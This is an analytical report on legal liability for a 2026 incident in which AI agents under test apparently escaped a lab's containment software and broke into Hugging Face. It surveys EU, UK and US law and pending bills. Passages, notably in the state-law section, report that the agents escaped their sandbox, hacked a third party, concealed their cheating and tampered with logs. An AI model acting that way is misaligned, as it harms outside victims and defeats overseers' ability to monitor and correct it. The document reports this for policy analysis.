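Placing a product on the market means supplying it in the EU for the first time in the course of business. OpenAI had not supplied the research prototype to anyone. GPT-5.6 Sol was already public, but a victim would struggle to show that the version on sale had the same defect as the unfiltered version tested.

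Putting a product into service means using it in the EU for the first time in the course of business, if nobody has already placed it on the market. Running a prototype in an American data centre would not meet this definition, even if the prototype later attacked a European computer. The victim could argue that the prototype was first used in the EU when it ran code there, but that seems a strained way to describe a break-in.

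The result could be different if the lab ran the same test in Ireland. The definition does not require anyone to use the product for its intended purpose, and a company that tests a model it hopes to profit from is probably engaged in commercial activity. The lab would answer that putting a product into service means starting to operate it, not experimenting on it. The European Union's examples are lifts, machinery and medical devices, which would support the lab's reading. No court has decided the question yet.

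In a case like July's, a patient injured after an escape could therefore use the directive to claim from the vendor that made the containment software without proving fault, but might have to sue the lab under ordinary national law. This is odd because the lab chose to run the test and knew much more about the danger. The vendor could try to recover some of its payment from the lab, but the directive's rule on recourse covers only companies that are liable under it.

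The vendor might also avoid liability. If JFrog had supplied OpenAI's copy of Artifactory in the United States, it could argue that that copy was never on the EU market. The victim would respond that the product is the release, which JFrog also sells in Europe. This question is more likely to arise with software than with physical products, because identical copies of software can be in many countries at once.

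### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU has also adopted security rules for vendors. The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU, including self-hosted programs like Artifactory. Its main duties apply from December 11, 2027. Vendors will have to:

- release products without known exploitable vulnerabilities
- ship them with secure default settings
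- test their security regularly
- fix vulnerabilities promptly and provide security updates, usually for at least five years

The reporting duties started earlier, on September 11, 2026, and cover products already on the market. Once a vendor learns that attackers are actively exploiting a flaw, it has 24 hours to send the authorities an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. It must send a final report within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. It must also inform affected users.

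These duties did not yet apply at the time of the July escape. The flaw in JFrog's August 28 advisory could be an early test of them, because attackers were reportedly exploiting it by September. The public record does not show exactly when JFrog learned of the exploitation or whether it sent a report.

Another escape from a lab might not trigger the reporting duty. The Act defines an actively exploited vulnerability as one that a "malicious actor" has exploited without the system owner's permission. OpenAI had not permitted its agents to take over Artifactory, but it is hard to say who the malicious actor was. JFrog could argue that the agents were not legal persons and that OpenAI had no malicious intent. Regulators should reject that argument, because other customers need the warning just as urgently no matter who found the flaw.

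A vendor that breaks the main duties can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to late reports, and none of the money from either kind of fine goes to victims. Small companies are exempt from fines if they miss only the 24-hour deadline. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2025) extended that exemption to the largest fines, which it had not originally covered.

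A breach could still help a victim in court. Under the Product Liability Directive, it could lead to a presumption that the product was defective, provided the requirement was meant to prevent this kind of harm. An unsafe default setting would fit this rule well. A late report would fit less well because it is a failure by the company and not a feature of the product, but it would be useful evidence if an earlier warning could have prevented the harm.

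Shipping software with an unknown flaw does not breach the ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities. A victim would have to rely on the testing duty and argue that it now requires vendors to scan their code with AI models. But scanning may reveal more flaws than a vendor can quickly repair, and the vendor might then have to delay a release because it knows some of them are exploitable.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

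In 2022 the European Commission also proposed a directive on fault-based claims over AI. Claimants would still have had to prove fault, but courts could have presumed, under certain conditions, that the fault caused the AI's behaviour. Courts could also have ordered disclosure about high-risk AI systems. Unlike the Product Liability Directive, the proposal would have helped companies as well as individuals. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

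The July escape has revived the argument. In a European Parliament debate on October 22, the Socialist politician Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, wants a liability act that covers testing and development, which would extend liability to unreleased models. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full set of rules.

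Kokalari's answer is incomplete because the AI Act regulates developers but gives a hacked company no right to compensation. The Act could still produce useful evidence. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, an interview with Jahangir (2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute explains that the Commission gained powers on August 2 to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models, and began asking developers about their safety practices about three weeks later. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta reportedly received requests.

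The withdrawn directive would probably have made little difference to Hugging Face, because OpenAI has published enough to connect its agents with the break-in, and the proposal left the question of which losses qualify for compensation to national law. The directive would have been more useful against a lab that kept its records private.

National laws differ on those losses. In France, anyone who causes damage through fault must generally pay for it, including purely financial damage. In Germany, the basic negligence rule protects listed interests such as health and property, but not wealth in general. Victims there can also sue over the breach of a law meant to protect them, and might argue that the Cyber Resilience Act is such a law. No court appears to have decided that yet.

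### The British taskforce on AI harms

England and Wales have no special liability law for AI either. On July 7, 2026, a panel of legal experts called the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published a statement by Lavy, Munden and colleagues on how existing private law applies. The statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, covers only harm that nobody caused deliberately. Lavy told the Law Gazette that they had avoided saying what the law should be.

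The statement does not bind judges, but it may influence them, since a senior judge, Sir Geoffrey Vos, chairs the taskforce. Whittaker, who was on the expert group for the statement, adds in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that courts have widely cited the taskforce's earlier statements on digital assets.

The taskforce expects contracts to settle most disputes between companies in an AI supply chain, and negligence law to settle most claims by outsiders. Its conclusion most relevant to an escape is that a developer or user of an AI system is "highly likely" to be liable for harm from the system's autonomous acts, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable", as quoted in Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*. Much depends on what the system can do and how closely people supervise it, or should have supervised it.

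OpenAI would be in a weak position on those factors, given the purpose of its tests and the earlier escapes. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) notes that a developer of a general-purpose model is usually less likely to be liable for unforeseeable uses. That principle would not help OpenAI much, because it was using the models itself.

The word "highly" may be too strong for other cases. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the taskforce also accepts that judges may find it hard to hold AI providers liable for very autonomous systems unless the law of negligence develops. English law also has an economic loss rule. In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), contractors cut a factory's power cable. The factory recovered £368 for metal damaged in its furnace and £400 for the lost profit on that metal, but not £1,767 for other metal it could not process during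 the power cut. Hugging Face would again need to show that its servers had been damaged.

In its statement, the taskforce also thinks a developer of an AI application may be more likely to owe a duty of care if it has already been issuing updates to address risks. A victim could apply the same reasoning to a vendor such as JFrog, which regularly repairs Artifactory. A&O Shearman acknowledges that this could discourage updates, but expects the fear of liability for leaving a product unsafe to outweigh that effect. That seems right for a vendor with paying customers, who would not accept a product without updates.

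A vendor might also owe a duty because it created a source of danger, though the taskforce expects such cases to be rare in AI. In *Begum v Maran* (2021), the Court of Appeal let a claim proceed against a company involved in selling an old ship that ended up in a dangerous Bangladeshi scrapyard, where a worker died. The company allegedly knew where the ship was likely to go. JFrog had less reason to know that an AI lab would use Artifactory to contain a hacking model.

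The final statement added a discussion of non-delegable duties, and Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) summarises that discussion. A hospital, for example, could be liable to a patient for a fault in an outside company's AI tool even if the hospital had been careful. It could then seek a contribution from that company under a 1978 statute. A lab has no comparable relationship with the strangers its model might attack, so it would probably owe them only a duty of ordinary care.

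If both the lab and the vendor were liable, the same statute would let a judge divide the loss in whatever way was just and equitable. A contract between them could still limit or exclude either one's claim for contribution from the other.

### When an English court can reject a liability cap

The Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 requires many limits on liability between businesses to be reasonable. This applies to limits on liability for negligence, and for breach of contract when the customer is dealing on the vendor's written standard terms. The vendor has to prove that the limit was reasonable when the parties made the contract. If the limit is a sum of money, the court considers the vendor's resources and whether it could have bought insurance. No term can exclude liability for death or injury caused by negligence.

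Courts have enforced some caps on software suppliers' liability and rejected others. In *St Albans v International Computers* (1996), faulty software overcounted a council's taxpayers, so the council set a local tax too low and lost about £1.3 million. The contract capped the supplier's liability at £100,000, although the supplier had £50 million of insurance, and the courts refused to enforce the cap. In *Watford Electronics v Sanderson* (2001), the buyer of a failed computer system claimed £5.5 million, but the Court of Appeal enforced a cap equal to the system's price, about £105,000. The court was reluctant to interfere with a deal between two experienced businesses of similar bargaining power.

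A small British lab that accepted a vendor's standard terms would be in a similar position to the council. If it paid £20,000 a year, a cap of one year's fees would be tiny compared with the likely loss from an escape. A large lab that had negotiated its terms would be closer to Watford's position. Either would have a better chance of defeating the cap than a business suing for ordinary negligence in California, where courts usually enforce such caps. But English law has no general rule against limiting liability for gross negligence, so the customer would have to rely on the reasonableness test in those cases too.

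HMRC, the tax authority, would have less protection than the small lab. Its contract with JFrog used the government's form, not JFrog's, so the test would probably apply to its claims for breach of contract only if they involved negligence. The Act would not protect a foreign lab if English law governed its contract only because the parties chose it, and some international supply contracts are also exempt.

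### Intent under the Computer Misuse Act

Britain's hacking law raises the same problem of intent as American computer-access law. Under section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits an offence only if they intend to gain access to a program or data and know that the access is unauthorised. Mishcon de Reya doubts that OpenAI had that intent. It sees a possible gap in the law because it is unclear whether carelessly or recklessly releasing a system that can hack should be a crime.

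Under section 3, a defendant can be reckless about whether an act will impair a computer, but must still know that the act is unauthorised. A lab that did not know its agents had escaped would therefore probably not be guilty under either section. Even a conviction would not give a hacked company a right to damages, because the Act does not create civil claims. The company would have to rely on negligence, or try to show that the lab had deliberately interfered with its property.

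### The review of British product liability law

Britain's strict product liability law, the Consumer Protection Act 1987, generally covers AI only when it is part of a physical product such as a car. Neither an AI model running on a lab's servers nor a downloaded copy of Artifactory would normally qualify. The Law Commission, an independent body that recommends legal reforms, announced on July 31, 2025 that it would review how the Act applies to software.

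Bringing software into the Act would help an injured patient more than Hugging Face, since the Act covers only injury and damage to private property. Northern Ireland will have different rules from the rest of the United Kingdom even before the review ends because, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*, it has to implement the EU's new directive by December 9, 2026. A person injured by defective software in Belfast could then have a claim that someone in London would not have.

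## The US dispute over making software vendors liable

The United States has no federal law that makes a software vendor pay for insecure code. The Biden administration proposed one in 2023, but Congress never passed it, and the Trump administration has since moved in the opposite direction. The escapes of 2026 led to several bills in Congress. Nearly all of them concern companies that make or use AI, so they would change little for a vendor like JFrog.

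### The 2023 proposal

The proposal comes from the White House's *National Cybersecurity Strategy* (2023). The administration argued that vendors bear too little of the cost of insecure products, partly because they can "fully disclaim liability by contract". It promised to work with Congress on a law with three main parts:

- Vendors with market power could no longer disclaim all liability in their contracts.
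- Software for certain high-risk uses would have to meet a higher standard of care.
- Vendors that developed and maintained their software securely would get a safe harbour, meaning protection from liability. It would draw on the Secure Software Development Framework, a set of recommended practices from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency.

The administration accepted that even the best security programme misses some flaws, so it wanted vendors to be liable only if they had failed to take reasonable precautions. It also wanted to exempt open-source developers whose code ends up in someone else's commercial product.

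The security expert Bruce Schneier says in *New National Cybersecurity Strategy* (2023) that he had advocated vendor liability since at least 2003. In 2020 Congress's Cyberspace Solarium Commission recommended making vendors liable for damage from flaws they knew about and had not patched. Under that rule, JFrog would not be liable for the flaw of July 8, 2026, because it did not know about it. The 2023 proposal went further because it could make a vendor liable for careless development before anyone had found a particular flaw.

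The proposal was short on detail, as the law firm Morrison Foerster pointed out in *The Biden Administration's National Cybersecurity Strategy Calls for a Shift*. The White House planned to begin with a legal symposium on how a liability system might work. No liability law had been enacted when the administration left office in January 2025.

### Secure-software forms and the 2026 strategy

The government had more direct power over the software it bought. Under a 2022 policy, federal agencies had to collect a signed form from each vendor attesting that the vendor followed secure development practices. The form gave a third party who was hacked no right to compensation. But the government could sue a contractor that knowingly lied to it about security, so vendors had a reason to take the form seriously.

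The Trump administration dismantled this system in two steps. It first withdrew a Biden order to write the forms into federal procurement rules, according to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026). Then, on January 23, 2026, White House budget director Russell Vought cancelled the requirement itself, calling the old rules "unproven and burdensome" in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026). Each agency now decides what to ask of vendors, and may still use the form or require a list of a product's components.

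An expert quoted in the Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Experts Weigh in on the 2026 Cyber Strategy* (2026) called the rollback "deeply concerning". Vought has a point that paperwork can displace security work, and no signed form would have revealed the flaws in Artifactory. But a form that every federal vendor had to sign would have given courts a convenient benchmark for reasonable care. Without that benchmark, a victim has to rely more on expert witnesses to prove what a careful vendor does.

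The current national strategy, the White House's *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (March 2026), mentions liability once, in a promise to streamline regulation to "reduce compliance burdens, address liability, and better align regulators". In that context, the administration probably means to reduce companies' liability. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) also describes the strategy as a departure from the 2023 plan. But the phrase is too vague to be conclusive, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Analyzing "President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America"* (2026) notes that the administration left the details to later decisions.

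Jim Dempsey, a cybersecurity law specialist, had tried to persuade the new administration to keep the idea of vendor liability. In *The MAGA Case for Software Liability* (2025), he argued that more secure software would serve Trump's goals on national security, government efficiency and innovation. The 2026 strategy includes some of those goals but does not adopt vendor liability as a way to reach them.

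The July escape did not change the administration's approach. In August the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, warned that overly prescriptive rules could be obsolete within 48 hours (CIO Dive, 2026). This is a fair objection to detailed rules, but it is weaker against liability because courts can apply a duty of reasonable care to whatever tools exist at the time, as Hand did with the tugs' radios.

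On September 29, Trump met AI executives, who signed safety commitments that he called "morally binding". According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026), the commitments make every company "responsible for developing its own technology safely". A moral commitment gives a hacked company no legal basis to sue. A regulator might still accuse a company of deceptive conduct for signing the commitments and secretly ignoring them.

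### Four ways to write a liability law

The Atlantic Council's *Design questions in the software liability debate* (2024) explains that "software liability" covers several quite different systems. Supporters of liability disagree about whether a court should examine the vendor's development practices, its code, or its contract.

Legal scholars Derek Bambauer and Melanie Teplinsky propose a minimum standard of practice in *Shields Up for Software* (2023). The law would list the worst development practices, and a vendor that used one would automatically be liable for the resulting harm. The list might sensibly include shipping every copy with the same default password. The advantage is clarity, since a judge would not have to assess a vendor's whole engineering programme and even a very small company could avoid the listed mistakes.

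In *Standards for Software Liability* (2024), Dempsey starts with the product instead, proposing that a vendor be liable if its software contained any of a list of well-known kinds of defect. This would help victims most by making defects easier to prove, because an expert can often identify one from the software itself, without the vendor's internal records. The rule could also cover a zero-day, since a previously unknown flaw may be of a well-known kind. Missing permission checks, for example, appear on a widely used list of dangerous weaknesses from the research organisation MITRE, and Unit 42 found that permission flaws were among the main problems in Java programs. If the flaw of July 8 was one of these, JFrog could be liable under Dempsey's rule even if it had tested Artifactory carefully.

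Both papers combine these rules with a safe harbour, under which vendors that follow good practices would not have to pay for flaws that were hard to find. A safe harbour rewards spending on security before anything goes wrong and lets vendors know roughly what that will cost. But the approved practices can become outdated. The February 2022 version of NIST's framework predates effective AI scanning, so a vendor might have followed it faithfully in 2026 without using an AI model to check its code. The Biden administration foresaw this problem and wanted the safe harbour to incorporate new tools for finding flaws.

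The remaining approach is to forbid certain contract terms, which is meant to address Rustad and Koenig's complaint about one-sided licences. Most customers cannot inspect the code, and they cannot find better terms elsewhere if every competitor disclaims the same liability.

The 2023 proposal might not have helped OpenAI. It would have stopped vendors with market power from "fully" disclaiming liability, but JFrog's standard terms already accept liability up to a year's fees. JFrog could also have denied having market power. An effective law would have to set a minimum amount of liability and restrict vendors' ability to exclude payments to outsiders.

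| Design | Would JFrog have to pay for the July 8 flaw? |
|---|---|
| Minimum standard of practice | Only if it had used a listed bad practice, which nothing public suggests |
| Listed defects | Possibly, if the flaw was of a listed kind |
| Safe harbour for good process | No, if JFrog had followed the process and the flaw was hard to find |
| Terms that a contract cannot waive | Possibly to OpenAI, but not to Hugging Face |

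Hugging Face would benefit from the first two designs only if the law also gave rights to third parties and covered purely financial loss. If a legislature left either point to existing tort law, most hacked companies would get no compensation.

### The opponents' objections

Opponents worry most about cost. Morrison Foerster warned in a 2023 analysis that potentially massive liability could discourage companies with few resources from innovating. Some security work costs about the same whatever a company's size. If an adequate security programme cost $500,000 a year, it would take less than 0.1% of JFrog's revenue at its 2026 rate, but a quarter of the revenue of a company with $2 million in sales.

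The 2023 proposal partly addressed this by limiting its ban on disclaimers to vendors with market power. A safe harbour could also set lower requirements for small companies. But a small vendor's flaw can do as much damage as a large one's, as NotPetya showed, so it would be hard to justify fully exempting small vendors whose products guard something dangerous.

Some also fear that liability would make vendors more secretive. In an IBM article, Ryan Kalember of the security company Proofpoint said that the threat of liability "will always discourage transparency" (Reed, 2023). OpenAI's experience supports his view to some extent. It published a detailed report on its failures in August, and by November it faced two lawsuits over the incident. A good law would protect vendors that report and fix their flaws promptly, and punish concealment severely enough that hiding a flaw would be worse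 for a vendor than reporting it.

Commercial products contain a great deal of open-source code that volunteers wrote and gave away, and those volunteers might stop if they could be sued. Unit 42 found 1,280 flaws in open-source packages that other programs depend on, and 4,141 cases where those flaws exposed another application.

The usual reply is to hold the company that sells the finished product responsible, as the Biden administration proposed and the EU has largely done, because that company earns money from the code and can test it. In 2014 the security expert Dan Geer proposed making vendors liable for damage their software causes in normal use, unless they give customers the source code and let them remove parts they do not want. Vendors that did so would owe at most a refund. This would protect most volunteers without a special exemption, though few customers have the skill to remove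 parts of the code.

The oldest objection to liability is that nobody can write flawless code. That is true, but most supporters would hold vendors liable only for careless mistakes, just as courts hold surgeons liable only for deaths caused by carelessness. The objection is more persuasive against Dempsey's list of defects, because a careful vendor might still miss one example of a familiar mistake among millions of lines. That is a good reason to list only defects that vendors can reliably find.

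Some people also object to making a vendor pay for a criminal's act. A commenter on Schneier's blog asked whether a carmaker should be responsible when somebody steals a car. Carmakers have paid over thefts, though. In 2023 Hyundai and Kia agreed to a settlement worth about $200 million with owners of cars that lacked a common anti-theft device and had become notoriously easy to steal.

### Who can avoid the harm most cheaply

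In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the party that could have avoided an accident most cheaply should bear its cost. That party then has a reason to take precautions, and society avoids paying for more expensive ones. The Biden administration reasoned similarly in 2023, when it wanted to place responsibility on those "most capable of taking action to prevent bad outcomes" and not on end-users.

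OpenAI was an end-user of Artifactory, but it knew far more about the danger than JFrog did. Chris Painter, the president of METR, told senators that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in the test and that roughly 700 of them took part in the break-in at Hugging Face (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). OpenAI could watch those agents, stop them, or add another barrier. JFrog could do none of this, but it could repair a flaw once and protect every customer that installed the fix.

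The hypothetical package cache from earlier shows how these advantages compare. Its customers are two labs, each with a 2% chance a year of an escape costing $20 million, and 5,000 ordinary companies, each with a 0.2% chance a year of an intrusion costing $1 million. A customer can add a second barrier, which costs it $300,000 a year and stops nine out of ten incidents. The vendor can redesign the software, which costs it $3 million a year and stops half of incidents.

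| Harm | Precaution | Cost a year | Loss prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escapes from the two labs | Each lab adds a barrier | $600,000 | $720,000 |
| Escapes from the two labs | Vendor redesigns the product | $3 million | $400,000 |
| Intrusions at 5,000 companies | Each company adds a barrier | $1.5 billion | $9 million |
| Intrusions at 5,000 companies | Vendor redesigns the product | $3 million | $5 million |

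The labs can prevent escapes more cheaply than the vendor can, but the vendor can prevent ordinary hacking more cheaply. The two precautions also affect each other. Once the vendor has redesigned the product for its ordinary customers, each lab's chance of an escape falls to 1%. A second barrier would then prevent only $180,000 of expected loss, which is less than it costs. A lab with a 30% chance before the redesign, perhaps because its agents have escaped before, would still face a 15% chance afterward. The barrier would prevent $2.7 million of that lab's expected loss and still be well worth its cost.

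In 1972 Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff refined the test to ask who was in the best position to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of preventing them, and to act on the result. This test favours making the lab pay for an escape, since only the lab knows how capable its model is and how long the test will run. But if the lab always paid everything, the vendor would have less reason to repair flaws that let models out. California's comparative fault system is better suited to a case where both could have helped prevent the escape, provided that a liability cap doesn't cancel the vendor's share.

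If the law puts the cost on the wrong company, the lab and the vendor can also shift it in their contract, through a higher price or an indemnity. The victim has no chance to bargain, so making sure the victim is paid matters more than which company pays first.

### When finding flaws becomes cheap

AI has made it cheaper for vendors to prevent harm. Google's OSS-Fuzz, an automated testing service, helped find about 10,000 vulnerabilities in its first seven years, while Unit 42's AI system found more than that in two months. If AI scanning could halve the risk in the example for $200,000 a year, it would be worth buying even if the two labs were the vendor's only customers. Vendors will therefore find it harder to argue that the customer should have taken all the precautions.

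Attackers can use the same tools. Unit 42 found 85 of its findings already in public records, most of them published two to eight weeks after its own system had found them. Other people were evidently searching the same code, and some may have been criminals. Attackers can also study a patch to work out what it repairs, and companies take an average of 55 days to install one, according to Unit 42. A vendor's fix therefore doesn't protect customers until they install it, and a customer that delays should expect a larger share of the blame.

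AI labs have the best tools for finding flaws in vendors' software. OpenAI could have asked one of its own models to look for flaws in Artifactory, on an isolated machine, before relying on it to contain thousands of agents. The search might have failed, but the agents' later results suggest that it would have found something. In 2025, OpenAI adopted a policy for reporting flaws that it finds through its own use of other companies' software. By default, the policy gives vendors no deadline for a fix. This is considerate to vendors, but a lab that knows of an unpatched flaw in its containment software should stop relying on that software until the vendor fixes it.

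JFrog's terms forbid customers from using AI to exploit vulnerabilities, which could discourage testing that would make everyone safer. A law on contract terms could usefully protect customers that test a product in good faith and report what they find.

Cheap scanning also exposes a defect in the Solarium Commission's rule. If vendors are liable only for flaws they know about, they may be legally safer not looking for them. A better rule would make vendors liable for flaws that a careful vendor would have found and fixed in time.

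### Federal bills on AI liability

Congress has concentrated on AI developers. In 2025, Senator Dick Durbin, a Democrat, introduced the AI LEAD Act (*S. 2937*) with Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican. The bill would treat AI systems as products. Federal and state attorneys general and private parties could sue on grounds including defective design and failure to warn, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *One Pager AI LEAD Act*.

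The bill would suit the July escape better than the EU's directive in one respect. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act* counts someone as a developer if they produce an AI system for "the person's own personal or commercial use", so the bill could cover an unreleased prototype. It also covers harm to businesses, so Hugging Face could at least try to use it.

The bill would probably not cover JFrog. But its definition of an AI system is broad, and includes "other algorithmic or computational methods" besides machine learning, as quoted in Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*. A lawyer might argue that a program deciding who may download a file meets this definition, though a court would probably reject that argument in a law about AI. A sandbox vendor is at greater risk of liability, because the bill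 also covers AI components inside larger products. If the sandbox used an AI model to monitor the agents and the monitor failed, the vendor could be liable as a developer.

Another part of the bill deals with unconscionable limits on liability, but it would do little to help OpenAI in a claim against JFrog if JFrog is not an AI developer. Critics oppose the whole approach, and Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that it would set back American AI and the economy.

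Hawley returned to the subject after the escape, announcing a bill on September 29, 2026, that would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, and would apply criminal hacking penalties to both. Roll Call described the bill as still to come, but later on October 1 Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* that Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy had introduced it.

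A recklessness standard would remove the need to prove intent or knowledge, which is the main obstacle under existing computer-access law. OpenAI was both the designer and the user in July, and its decision to restart the tests is the obvious evidence of recklessness. Recklessness is still harder to prove than negligence. Hawley told senators his aim was "if you break it, you pay for it", but that slogan better describes strict liability.

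Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor who testified at the same hearing, did recommend strict liability. According to Liu, Ohm would apply it if agents caused injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. Hugging Face's loss would fall outside those categories unless a court or regulator treated the platform as critical infrastructure.

A draft from Lori Trahan, a House Democrat, is more clearly meant to help third parties. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that her CLAIM Act would make it easier for them to sue AI developers. The draft targets developers, so it would not obviously affect JFrog. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a separate framework for catastrophic risks on the same day, October 7.

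A discussion draft called the Trump America AI Act would place a duty of care on AI developers and the companies that deploy their systems, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). The RISE Act, a U.S. Senate bill, would instead protect AI developers from some claims when professionals such as doctors use their products, but it was not written for a lab that runs its own model.

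Most of the other responses to the escape would regulate AI without compensating anyone. A July bill, introduced within days of OpenAI's disclosure, would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down dangerous models, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*. The Stop Rogue AI Act, introduced in September, would have NIST write standards for using agents securely, including tamper-proof logs of what agents do. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that these standards would be voluntary for most organisations. A victim's lawyer could still present them to a jury as evidence of what reasonable care requires.

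None of these bills had become law by early December. Ryan Clarkson, a lawyer who sues AI companies, told Axios that there is "complete political gridlock in Washington" and that private lawsuits can do some of what legislation would. He has an interest in saying so, but Congress's record on software liability since 2023 supports his claim of gridlock.

### State laws for frontier labs

State legislatures have done more than Congress. Three states have passed laws that regulate developers of the most advanced models, and the requirements mostly apply to large companies.

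| Law | Takes effect | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, with annual independent audits from 2028 |

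California's law was already in force in July, but it defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Losing control of a model counts only if somebody dies or is injured. A model's deception of its developer can also count if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Painter testified that OpenAI's agents had spent days trying to conceal their cheating and tried to interfere with logs. That looks like deception, and the test was designed to measure hacking rather than to provoke deception. But OpenAI could dispute that the agents' conduct made a catastrophe more likely.

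SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around their oversight. If a lab broke its own framework, a victim would have useful evidence of carelessness. But neither SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act lets a hacked company sue a lab for breaking the law's safety rules. Public officials enforce both laws, and any penalties go to the state. In New York, penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation.

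After the escape, Scott Wiener and Alex Bores, who sponsored the California and New York laws, joined an Illinois legislator in asking AI companies to agree on an industry-wide safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). In June, Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte published a draft federal bill that would block state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, the bill would impose national duties similar to the states', including audits and incident reports, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). The final wording would determine whether the bill also displaces California's ban on blaming an AI's autonomy.

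The three state laws do not cover a company that only supplies software to a lab. They would apply to JFrog only if it developed a frontier model itself. The laws could still affect vendors through the labs they supply. From 2028, an auditor in Illinois may ask a lab for evidence that its containment works, and the lab will probably ask the vendor of its containment software for the same evidence.
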